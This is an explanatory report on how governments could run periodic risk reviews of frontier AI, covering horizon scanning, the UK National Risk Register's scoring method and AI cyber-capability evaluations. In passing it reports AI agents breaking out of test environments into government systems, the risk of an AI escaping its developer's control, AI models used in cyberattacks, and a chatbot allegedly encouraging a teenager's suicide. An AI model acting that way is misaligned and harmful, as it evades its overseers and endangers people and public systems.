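# Periodic government risk reviews of frontier AI in national security, health and education

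## What a periodic risk review of frontier AI is

A periodic risk review of frontier AI is a government's assessment of what the most capable AI systems could do to the country. A named body produces it on a set schedule to inform decisions. Governments already assess floods and pandemics in a similar way. The UK, for example, keeps a national risk register that lists serious risks with the likelihood and impact of each. AI is harder to assess because it changes so much between editions. Much of the material for a review already exists in laboratory tests, company reports and parliamentary inquiries, which are easily mistaken for the review itself.

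### What counts as frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and the systems built on them. The first half of this definition follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested. The report describes foundation models as expensive general-purpose models on which developers build many different applications, and frontier models as the most capable of these. Our definition includes systems because what a model can do depends on the prompts it receives, the tools its users connect to it and the software around it, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains. For example, a model with access to a command line and a week to work is more hazardous than the same model when it can only write text.

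Any list of frontier models dates quickly. Bommasani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples in March 2025, and neither would make the list in December 2026. Lawmakers want a firmer definition. According to the US think tank Third Way, they most often define a frontier model by the number of computing operations used to train it. A bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July instead covers any model, or combination of models, that performs well (or could after modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A computing threshold lets a company check whether the law applies to it. It is less useful to a reviewer, because a model that can shut down a hospital concerns the health minister however much computing was used to train it.

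The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the leading systems could search and digest large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse scientific material, produce realistic synthetic media and help people plan multi-step work. Their skill at breaking into computers has improved sharply since the spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had compromised a much better defended network without human help. Defenders can use the same skills. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)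 credits two pilots with helping to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in British government systems. Control over AI systems is less reliable than their abilities. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists among recent incidents AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

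### Five features

An assessment of the risks of frontier AI is a periodic risk review if it has a fixed scope, a named owner, a recurring schedule, a stated method and a recipient who must make a decision.

A fixed scope means that reviewers ask the same questions about the same sectors each time. If one edition covers hospitals and the next covers only banks, nobody can tell whether hospitals have become safer. The owner is a body whose head has to explain a rating that turned out badly wrong. The schedule sets the date of the next edition before anyone knows what it will contain. Without a schedule, reviews tend to follow scares and lapse in quiet years. A government can still start an out-of-cycle review in response to a stated trigger, such as an incident or a new capability. The method is a written account of how reviewers get from evidence to rating. It lets outsiders dispute the result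 and gives some assurance that a rating rose because the danger grew, not because the staff changed.

The fifth feature, that someone has to act on the result, is the easiest to leave out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a scorecard of official AI oversight, has a risk-monitoring checklist that comes close to the other four. It covers whether an official institution is responsible, whether an official risk inventory or assessment exists, how regularly it appears, and whether updates are recorded. The checklist does not cover whether anyone has to act on the result, so a government could meet every item with a document that no minister ever answers. The Commons committee is firmer on this, holding that decisions about which risks society should accept rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. It also notes that AISI, despite its expertise, is not a regulator.

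The closest existing example may be a series of assessments by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. In the first, the NCSC thought the more advanced uses of AI in hacking were unlikely before 2025. In a later one, covering the period to 2027, it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers. The newest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), has projections to 2028. The NCSC is clearly responsible for the series and the subject stays the same, so readers can compare editions. To make the series a full review, the government would have to commit to a date for each next edition, widen the subject beyond cyber attack and require a minister to respond.

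### What a minister would learn from each instrument

Suppose a company releases a new model that can break into hospital networks. The health minister can use several tools, each to answer a different question.

A capability evaluation tests what one model can do. AISI's test of the two OpenAI models is roughly of this kind. Its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, in a median of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The minister would learn from this result that the ability is real, recent and cheap. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards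 and the network had a misconfiguration, so the result doesn't predict what a criminal could do with the public version. The Federation of American Scientists calculates risk by multiplying the threat, the weaknesses that let the threat through, and the consequences. An evaluation measures only the capability part of the threat. Others would have to assess whether anyone intends to attack a hospital, how many hospitals run old software, and what happens to patients when their records are unavailable.

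The developer's own risk report goes further, and on paper it can look much like a government review. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises it, companies that sign must identify systemic risks, write scenarios for them, run up-to-date evaluations and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The minister could learn a good deal from this about the model and its safeguards, but companies choose which risks to look for, and that leaves gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave most developers a score near zero for commitments to find previously unknown risks, and every developer less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, treats OpenAI's framework as typical in concentrating on cybersecurity, biological and chemical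 dangers, and AI that improves itself. Those categories would include a cyberattack on hospitals but not a slow loss of skill among junior doctors or schoolchildren. No single company can see how much all the other companies' models add to the danger, either.

An audit checks whether an organisation is doing what its rules or promises require. Under the FRONTIER Act, a US bill whose text Representative Trahan's office (2026) published in July, licensed outside bodies would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. The bill's term for this is "assessment", which can be confused with a review. The minister would learn from an audit whether the company that made the hospital-breaking model had followed adequate procedures. The company may well have done so, but that would not make the hospitals safer.

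A licence lets an authority permit or forbid a model. If the minister's government had licensed the model, the minister would know that it met some standard on the day of the decision, and the authority might be able to withdraw it. A review carries no such power. The Commons committee counts the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. But it also observes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are difficult to control once released, and that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A hospital in Leeds can therefore be attacked with a model that British officials never had the chance to refuse.

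That leaves the one-off inquiry, which is well suited to examining whether government as a whole is organised to handle the problem. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls on the US Congress to set one up on AI, citing the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001. A commission might usefully tell the minister that nobody is in charge of hospital cyber security. But it disbands after reporting, so it can't assess a stronger model released the following spring. The Commons report is a partial exception, as the first in a series from a long-term inquiry. However, the inquiry's next call for evidence is about an international convention, so the series is not returning to the same questions.

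A periodic review would draw on all of these but give the minister different information: how likely a serious AI-assisted attack on hospitals is over the next few years, how bad it could be, whether the risk has worsened since the last edition, and how it ranks against other demands on the same money. It would not certify any model as safe or stop a release. If the model appeared the week after publication, the minister would have to rely on the out-of-cycle trigger.

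### One full cycle

Ziosi and colleagues explain that most risk-management standards share a sequence: set the scope and criteria, identify risks, analyse their likelihood and consequences, decide which are acceptable, and reduce the rest. Reporting and monitoring happen alongside these steps. Because a government is responsible for many sectors, its review must also compare them, a step that a company's review usually lacks.

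The review cycle begins with horizon scanning, in which reviewers gather early signs of trouble from test results, incident reports, new research and people who run hospital computers. At this stage they would first notice that a model had got through a well-defended network. They will collect far more signs than they can assess, so they then choose which risks to assess. They select the hospital attack because it is plausible and the harm would be grave. They defer other risks and record why, so that the next team can see what was left out.

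For each remaining risk, the reviewers write a scenario specific enough to rate. "Criminals use AI against hospitals" is too vague. A usable scenario might be that in January a criminal gang uses an open-weight model to attack a shared supplier and locks the records of six large hospitals, which then divert ambulances and cancel operations for ten days. This is a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible form of the risk, and it lets everyone debate the same event. The reviewers then rate its likelihood and impact on fixed scales and record how confident they are.

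The review then compares sectors by exposure, which is how far a sector depends on AI systems or comes into contact with them, and by sensitivity, which is how badly the sector would suffer if the harm occurred. A university and a hospital might face the same intruder with the same tools, but the hospital is more sensitive because it has patients on ventilators.

The owner then publishes the findings, except whatever would help an attacker, and the minister responds by a set date. The response might be money for offline backups, a new legal duty or a refusal to act, with reasons. Measures could resemble those in the Cabinet Office's October 2026 announcement, in which the government undertook to explore better protection for hospitals and utilities against AI-related risk through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and to look at how operators could report near misses. Last, the reviewers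 check which measures were carried out and compare their earlier ratings with events. They update the review, record what they changed and why, and begin the next scan.

### The argument in four premises

All this takes staff, money and ministers' time. The case for spending them rests on four premises, and later sections test each one:

1. Frontier AI can do serious harm in sectors for which government answers.
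2. The risk changes fast enough to make a single assessment stale.
3. Government can get evidence good enough to assess the risk.
4. The assessment will change decisions.

The argument depends on all four. Without the first, AI risk would be a matter for companies and their customers. That view is hard to defend for hospitals in a country where the state runs most of them, but it is less clearly wrong elsewhere.

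If the second were false, one good inquiry would be enough. The clearest evidence for it comes from cyber security. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer than it did. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that frontier AI has changed their risk calculus. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the IT firm fromIT, says the NCSC now regards a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Other harms may change more slowly, so a review schedule that suits cyber security could be wasteful in education.

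A sceptic might question the third premise most. CSET describes critical information about frontier capabilities as siloed in private companies, and the Commons committee notes that AISI's work has relied on those companies' voluntary cooperation. CSET also gives examples of evidence that governments hold and companies lack, including US evaluations that use classified data to judge chemical and biological risks. There is some agreement that this information is needed. OpenAI accepts in its blueprint for a federal framework that effective governance requires visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), on the US executive order on frontier models, calls for verifiable evidence instead of institutional faith.

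The fourth premise is about politics more than AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, has proposed regular reports to Congress on AI and national security, along with contingency plans so that officials can act faster when a risk materialises. Pairing the two is sensible because a minister who reads a bad rating without a plan may do nothing for months. The review is also expensive, and it has no effect if ministers would have bought the same backups and passed the same laws without it.

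## How horizon scanning works and how well it has done

Horizon scanning is the part of a review that searches systematically for early signs of developments that may matter later, before anyone can estimate how likely they are. Governments need it because they cannot gather evidence about a risk that nobody has noticed.

People often confuse horizon scanning with forecasting and risk assessment. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital supplier's test system. A scanner writes a page about the event and explains why the health department might care. A forecaster estimates the probability that something will happen by a deadline, such as a 30% chance that criminals do the same to a working hospital by the end of next year. A risk assessor rates a written scenario, such as the ten-day loss of records at six hospitals.

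*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science, gives a reason not to rely on forecasts alone. Most forecasting models extend past trends and assume that the underlying system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable over longer periods. This criticism is fair for models but weaker for human forecasters, who can allow for a break in the trend. Even good forecasters need questions to answer, though, which horizon scanning supplies.

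### One scan from start to finish

Some of the best-documented scans come from wildlife conservation. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) traces them to 2006, when President Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed how these policies might affect the environment, and Sutherland thought they could have foreseen them if they had been looking. The group has run a scan every year since 2009. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) describes the seventeenth in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

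It began with 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers, who each submitted two to five little-known issues that might affect wildlife in the next five to ten years. They drew on their own research and consulted about 700 other people. This produced 96 issues. (Participants had prepared two of these with generative AI. The organisers gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final list.)

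The organisers then dropped six issues about current funding politics as out of scope and merged duplicates, which left 88 issues. Each participant scored all 88 alone and in confidence, from 1 to 1,000, for novelty and potential impact. People tire when they score a long list, so the organisers sent it out in three different orders. They turned the scores into ranks and removed issues that more than 55% of the panel had already heard of, although participants could argue for keeping any of them. That left 35 issues for discussion.

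Before the workshop in September 2025, each participant studied four or five issues that others had submitted. The panel then debated all 35 issues and scored each one again right after discussing it. The 15 with the highest median ranks made the published list. Sutherland and Ockendon explain that the organisers use the median instead of the mean to reduce bias, so that one enthusiast's extreme score can't put an issue on the list. The procedure is a modified Delphi study. In a standard Delphi study, experts give their judgements anonymously over several rounds and may revise them after seeing one another's reasons. In this version, the panel also meets to debate the issues.

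The conservation scan ends when its list is published, and nobody has to act on it. A government scan should also assign each shortlisted issue to a named official, who decides by a set date whether to send it for assessment, keep watching it or drop it.

A government would also have to change how issues are sifted. Sutherland and colleagues leave out well-known issues, such as cuts to research funding, because they want to tell readers something new. AI-assisted hacking would be left out for the same reason, yet it plainly needs assessing. So the scan can be only one of the ways to identify risks for a review. Staffing may be harder to fix. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have particularly struggled to find participants who understand a wide range of new technologies, and a government scanning for AI risks would need a whole panel of them.

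### The tools in the Futures Toolkit

The Government Office for Science offers officials twelve tools, grouped by whether they help to identify what is changing, work out what it would mean, or decide what to do now.

Five are for finding out what is changing. In the Office's version of a Delphi study, 12 to 16 experts list issues, pick their top ten and then rank the most popular. This ideally takes three to six months, by which time a stronger AI model may have come out. Seven Questions is an hour-long interview, pioneered at the oil company Shell, that opens by asking what the interviewee would want to know from a time traveller. For horizon scanning itself, the Office suggests starting with no more than ten scanners. If ten each write a page a week, the team has 60 pages after six weeks. A workshop then picks perhaps four to eight developments to report and places them on a grid of likelihood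 and impact, although scanning is meant to come before anyone can estimate likelihood. The grid is therefore best treated as a rough sort that the later assessment can overturn.

Driver mapping sorts the forces behind change by importance and certainty. Officials should act now on the important and certain ones, and build scenarios around the important but uncertain ones. The Three Horizons chart shows which present arrangements will fade, what may replace them and how the transition could go.

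The next four tools are used to explore consequences. To build scenarios, a group picks two important uncertainties and crosses them to get four possible futures. For AI, the uncertainties might be whether the strongest models are free to download and whether hospital security keeps up. SWOT analysis lists a policy's strengths and weaknesses along with the opportunities and threats around it. Visioning describes a future that people want. A futures wheel traces the knock-on effects of a single change.

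The last three methods are for planning action. Policy stress-testing tries a policy against each scenario to see where it fails. Backcasting works backwards from a preferred future to the steps that would lead there, and roadmapping lays out the stages towards a goal.

The futures wheel is the easiest method to illustrate. It takes at least six people and about 90 minutes. Suppose a group writes "Anyone can download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra" in the centre. They imagine that this has already happened and discuss what the world looks like. Then they fill the inner ring with effects in the first year, such as criminals attacking more small organisations, software makers using the same model to find flaws and issue fixes every few days, and insurers charging more for cyber cover.

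The group finishes that ring before starting the next, which covers the second and third years. Hospitals have to restart scanners and record systems more often because fixes are frequent, and some fall behind. More expensive insurance drives small software suppliers out of business. In the third ring, up to five years out, most hospitals buy from the two or three remaining suppliers, so a single break-in can stop dozens of hospitals at once. Finally, if several groups have drawn wheels, they compare and combine them.

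The exercise began with hackers and ended with a shortage of suppliers, a risk that an ordinary list of cyber threats might well have left out. But every link between the two is a guess, and a chain of plausible guesses can be improbable as a whole. The exercise still gives reviewers a question they can answer, which is how many hospitals depend on the same supplier.

### Programmes that already exist

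Singapore runs horizon scanning as part of its national security system. RSIS (2020), a Singaporean school of international studies, dates the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme to a security review in 2004 and a ministerial statement the following year. The programme's office was set up in the National Security Coordination Secretariat, a unit under the Prime Minister's Office, and it operates continuously rather than once a year. Ng (2013) describes a shared technology platform on which agencies look for emerging threats and opportunities and try to manage information overload and cognitive bias. *Integrating Foresight into Policy* (Brockmann, 2013) reports that the programme reorganised in 2012 into a Think Centre, a Solutions Centre and an Experimentation Centre. Its users are other government agencies. Ng shows scanning alongside scenario planning and a national security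 risk register, and scenario planning feeds into the government's yearly planning and budget cycles. This arrangement is close to what a periodic risk review would need, but a description of how the parts connect does not show that they have detected any threats or opportunities.

Canada publishes more. Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, drew up a list of 35 possible disruptions from literature, interviews and workshops. It then asked about 500 officials, foresight experts and others to rate each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and to estimate when it might happen. The top entry in its report, *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), is that people cannot tell what is true, which respondents expected in about three years. Cyberattacks that disable critical infrastructure come fourth, at four years, and "Artificial intelligence runs wild" comes sixth,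 at six. The staff added eight "underanticipated" disruptions, including the failure of antibiotics, that they thought respondents had underrated because people tend to treat what they can't imagine as improbable.

The timings are somewhat doubtful because averaging pulls estimates towards the middle. Respondents could choose anything from one year to more than ten, but the average for every disruption fell between two and ten years. If a minority expected a disruption the next year, the chart would not show it. The AI entry is also hard to check because it describes AI spreading quickly and society failing to keep up, which some people would have said was true in 2024.

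*Disruptions on the horizon* (2024) is intended for policymakers across government, but none of them has to respond to it. Its publication schedule is unclear, because the government's catalogue record describes it as annual but lists only the 2024 issue. Policy Horizons has since published two reports specifically about AI. *Foresight on AI* (2025) offers ten insights for decision makers, and a 2026 report of the same name presents four scenarios.

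The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban, has a scientific advisory board that works mainly through meetings and expert groups. On the board's advice, the OPCW (2025) set up a temporary group on AI, which started work in January 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), the group's report, came out 14 months later with recommendations on monitoring, outreach, verification, staff readiness and training for member states. The programme has a clear user in the director-general, who asks for the advice and responds in writing to the board's reports. The OPCW (2025) publishes those responses. The AI group concluded that, at the present pace of change, no single time-limited assessment could be enough, and it recommended continued monitoring, possibly with periodic assessments. Expert groups often recommend more expert work, but in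 this case AI had changed while the group was writing its report.

Every UK government department did some horizon scanning by 2016, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016). After a review in 2013, ultimate responsibility went to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, supported by a small team from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. This arrangement doesn't settle which minister must answer when a scan finds something.

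Health services do a narrower, more practical kind of scanning. In England, the Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University looks for medicines and devices approaching the market and alerts NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for. It scans continuously because new products keep arriving, and each notice covers a particular product. Scanners get years of warning about a medicine because it has to pass through trials and licensing, but a general-purpose chatbot can be in use on a ward the day after its release, even if no one has described it as a medical product.

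The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technology. A board divided equally between the two parties oversaw the office, which produced about 750 studies on subjects that congressional committees had asked about. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped its funding as part of cuts to Congress's own budget. Critics had complained that the studies were slow and duplicated work done elsewhere, but defenders thought Congress was losing its only independent source of technical advice. The office was easy to cut because committees could keep legislating without its studies.

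### How often scans turn out to be right

Few horizon scanners go back to check how their topics developed, but the conservation group has. In *Ten Years On* (2019), Sutherland and colleagues used the scientific literature and news coverage to judge how each of the 15 topics from their first scan, in 2009, had developed.

| What happened to the topic in ten years | Topics out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
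| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five successes include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Eleven out of 15 is a good result for topics that the panel chose partly because few people knew about them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the team assessed its own work and news coverage measures attention as well as harm. More seriously, the figures cover only topics that made the list, so they show how many alarms were justified but not how many important developments the panel missed. Misses are the bigger worry for a government. A better test would also follow the topics the panel rejected, to see whether the chosen ones proved more important.

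A later review by Sutherland and colleagues raises a different difficulty. It revisited six issues from their 2016 scan, including unregulated fishing in the central Arctic. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bars such fishing for at least 16 years. A count of which dangers arrived would record this as one that didn't, though its prevention may be the best outcome a scan could have. The researchers accept that they cannot tell whether listing an issue changed what happened to it.

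Artificial superintelligence was another of the six. A group of conservationists deserves some credit for listing it in 2016. But their evidence that it has developed is that AI now helps to identify species and process images, which is a long way from superintelligence. The more loosely an issue is worded, the easier it is to say later that it came true. Sutherland and Ockendon themselves find that specific issues do best, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic.

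### The UK's 2023 paper on generative AI

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is a closer test of how well horizon scanning works for AI. The government published it in October 2023, shortly before hosting the first international AI safety summit. The paper drew on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion. It is as much a forecast as a scan, because many of its judgements use a fixed scale of probability. "Unlikely" on this scale means 25–35%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, and "almost certain" at least 95%. Some of the judgements can therefore be checked against what happened.

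The paper excludes military uses and risks after 2025. It lists six main risks: cyber-attacks, new weaknesses in systems that use AI, loss of trust in information, political manipulation, careless use of AI in important systems, and instructions for weapons. Its main predictions turned out as follows.

| Prediction for the period to 2025 | Stated chance | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
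| Developers release larger, better language models | Almost certain | Correct |
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks once beyond them | Almost certain | Correct in at least some cases |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | They did not, though Chinese open models came much closer |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | It did not, but it automated a large part |
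| Physical supply chains still hold back sophisticated AI-assisted attacks by terrorists | Almost certain | No such attack is publicly known |
| AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | "More likely", no figure | Broadly correct for fraud and hacking |
| Political and social risks become as significant as digital ones | No figure | Impossible to mark without a common measure |

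The paper predicted the direction of change well. Some of its correct predictions were easy, since hardly anyone in 2023 expected developers to stop releasing better models. Its prediction about unskilled attackers was more useful. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal who seemed unable to write working ransomware without help had used its Claude model to build some and sell it.

The government's hacking prediction was correct but could still mislead. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. That fell short of full automation, which the government had called unlikely by 2025, so the prediction held up. In April 2026, four months after the period ended, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated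 attack. A minister who had taken "unlikely by 2025" to mean "not for a long while" would have been poorly prepared. The end date reflected the scope of the analysis, not any change in the risk.

On weapons, the paper forecast that barriers such as equipment and practical know-how would remain but get lower. In March 2026, the OPCW's experts similarly warned that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals, and that automated laboratories, still found mostly in advanced research, were likely to spread.

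The paper's omissions matter more for a review meant to cover health and education. Schools do not appear among the six risks, and health care appears mainly as a sector that will become more productive. The paper also has no entry for harm that a chatbot might do to its user. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. The paper correctly said that unanticipated risks would almost certainly arise, but this warning was too general to help health officials prepare.

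One paper with a handful of numerical predictions cannot establish how accurate government scanning is. A single event cannot show whether 30% was the right probability for automated hacking. The same team would need to use the same scale over several editions to build a record that others could check.

### Lists that nobody uses

Critics often complain that horizon scanning produces long lists that officials admire and then ignore, and the complaint has some merit. Canada's 35 disruptions came with questions for decision makers to reflect on, but no duty to answer them. There is a similar example in conservation, though it involves a list of 100 priority research questions rather than a scan. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that some of the questions experts considered most relevant had attracted relatively few review articles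 a decade later. If researchers neglect questions written by people in their own field, busy ministers are unlikely to do more with a list from a foresight unit.

Scanners have tended to reply that prediction and visible results are the wrong standard. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports the conservation group's view that prediction is not the main value of scanning. The Government Office for Science says the benefits are often new ideas and bad ideas avoided, which are hard to trace to the exercise. Both points are reasonable, but scanners could use them to defend a useless scan as easily as a good one.

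A scan should be judged by what it sends on for assessment. The health scanners in Newcastle do their job if NICE hears about the right drug in time, even if ministers never read the whole database. To apply the same standard to AI, the review's owner would keep a record of every shortlisted item, who received it and what they decided. After a few editions, anyone could work out how many of the risks the government went on to assess had come from the scan, and how much warning it gave. They could also count the serious incidents in that period that the scan had missed.

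Under this standard, scanners may stick to safe choices because they know they will be judged on what they pass on, but surprises are most likely to come from the strange, low-ranked items. The Government Office for Science warns against writing up only the highest-scoring issues from a Delphi study, because the others may need more research or point to future controversy. A review could reserve a few places for items that one or two experts feel strongly about and the rest dismiss, and leave those items out of the score.

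Cost is a smaller obstacle than the complaint suggests. Sutherland and Ockendon put the conservation scan's whole budget at £9,000 a year, which presumably leaves out most of the participants' time. A government scan that handled secret intelligence and paid its experts would cost many times more, but still far less than the assessments that follow. The attention of the people who receive the shortlist is scarcer than money, because they have to turn each item into a scenario they can rate. They may manage that for five well-described items but probably not for 35.

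## Turning a possible AI harm into an assessed national risk

After a horizon scan produces a shortlist, officials must assess the items they keep so that ministers can compare them with risks such as floods and power cuts. The UK publishes enough about its method for outsiders to follow a risk through each stage, and some stages are poorly suited to AI.

The method is part of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Government departments and local emergency planning partnerships use the assessment. The UK government released a public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July.

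In the previous edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials grouped the most sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its scores. A group with one very grave risk and several mild ones will therefore look moderate. The main matrix has a single entry for cyber attacks on infrastructure, although the text describes separate attacks on hospitals, transport and telecommunications.

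### From a proposal to a score

According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk belongs to the lead department that handles the subject from day to day. The health department would be responsible for the risk of a cyber attack on hospitals. The risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control is harder to assign, because the science department handles AI policy but other departments are responsible for whatever the system damages.

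Not every proposed risk is included. Guidance for an earlier edition, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes the tests for inclusion. In general, a risk needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable to it. The harm had to be serious enough to challenge central government. Officials also avoided listing several scenarios with similar consequences.

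Two of these rules make AI risks less likely to get their own entries. A hospital that loses its records to a gang suffers much the same harm whether or not the gang used AI, so officials would tend to add the new risk to the existing entry. They could also set a risk aside because there was too little evidence to assess it. That is reasonable for any single proposal, but a risk without an owner may never attract the research needed to include it.

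Once a risk is included in the assessment, the department works with experts to write a reasonable worst-case scenario. The scenario must be challenging but plausible, and based on evidence such as intelligence, data or a precedent. Using the worst plausible case for every risk stops departments from comparing a mild flood with a terrible fire. Under the earlier guidance, officials noted which risks might occur together but scored only single events. This could be a serious gap for AI, since a flaw in one widely used model might disrupt hospitals, banks and councils on the same day.

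The department then judges how likely the scenario is to happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks. The period for attacks is shorter because attackers' methods change faster than natural hazards do. For accidents and hazards, officials rely on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine them into one percentage.

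Impact comes next. Officials score the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, people's behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Disruption to health care and education counts under essential services. They then combine the results into one overall score. The 2025 edition has these bands for likelihood, with deaths and economic cost as examples of impact:

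| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because national emergencies are rare. Each step up multiplies the likelihood by about five. This lets officials fit a nuclear accident and a heatwave on one chart, but it puts a 6% risk and a 24% risk in the same band.

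Finally, panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, challenge the result, looking for uncertain evidence and inconsistent scores. Officials also record how confident they are and show the uncertainty as lines around the dot on each risk's own chart. More specialised work, including the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), now uses the same general approach.

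The government can score a risk without preparing for it properly. Severe space weather, in which eruptions on the sun disrupt satellites and power grids, has been on the register since 2011. In 2025 the government put its likelihood at 5–25% over five years. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found in March 2026 that responsibilities were still unclear and that the government had not said how much damage it would accept and had done little testing of its plans. The register had helped in one way, as the government had built up a respected forecasting service in the meantime.

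### Where AI appears in the 2026 register

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition contains 95 risks, of which 87 stand alone and 8 are linked scenarios. The guide describes AI as making other risks worse, chiefly cyber attacks, which it can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled people. It also gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials assess chronic risks separately, using a different method.

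Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in the edition. Several are digital: a cyber attack on water infrastructure, two kinds of disruption to data infrastructure, and a "digital resilience failure" like the global IT outage of July 2024. AI could contribute to any of these, but all of them could happen without it. The guide mentions no new entry for an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes.

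Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government gives a sophisticated attack on data centres a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact, with up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. The danger from AI could change a lot without changing such a rating. If better hacking tools tripled the chance of this attack from 7% to 21%, its likelihood score would still be 4, because both figures fall within the 5–25% range.

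As a partial remedy, the government requires the owner of each acute risk to show evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks, including AI, affect that risk. The department that owns the hospital attack risk can't repeat its old assessment and leave AI to somebody else. This arrangement should work fairly well for hacking and fraud, where AI strengthens a threat that officials already track, but it doesn't cover harms that fall under no listed acute risk.

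### Why the chronic assessment has no probability

Acute risks are events that could need an emergency response, while chronic risks gradually wear down security, the economy or people's way of life. In *Climate Change* (2025), an answer to Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis confirmed that the register focuses on acute risks likely to arise within two to five years, though officials consider how longer trends might alter those risks.

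Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The UK government now covers them separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which includes "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" among its 26 risks. The government did not place these risks on a likelihood scale because, it says, they are systemic and enduring, so the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well. Its staff instead reviewed research, used workshops to imagine possible futures, and mapped how the risks might worsen one another. In one example, AI-designed ransomware increases the number of attacks, firms try to hire more defenders, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many firms exposed.

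Estimating a probability requires a defined event and a deadline, and "the impact of AI" has neither. That impact has also already begun, so asking how likely it is makes little sense.

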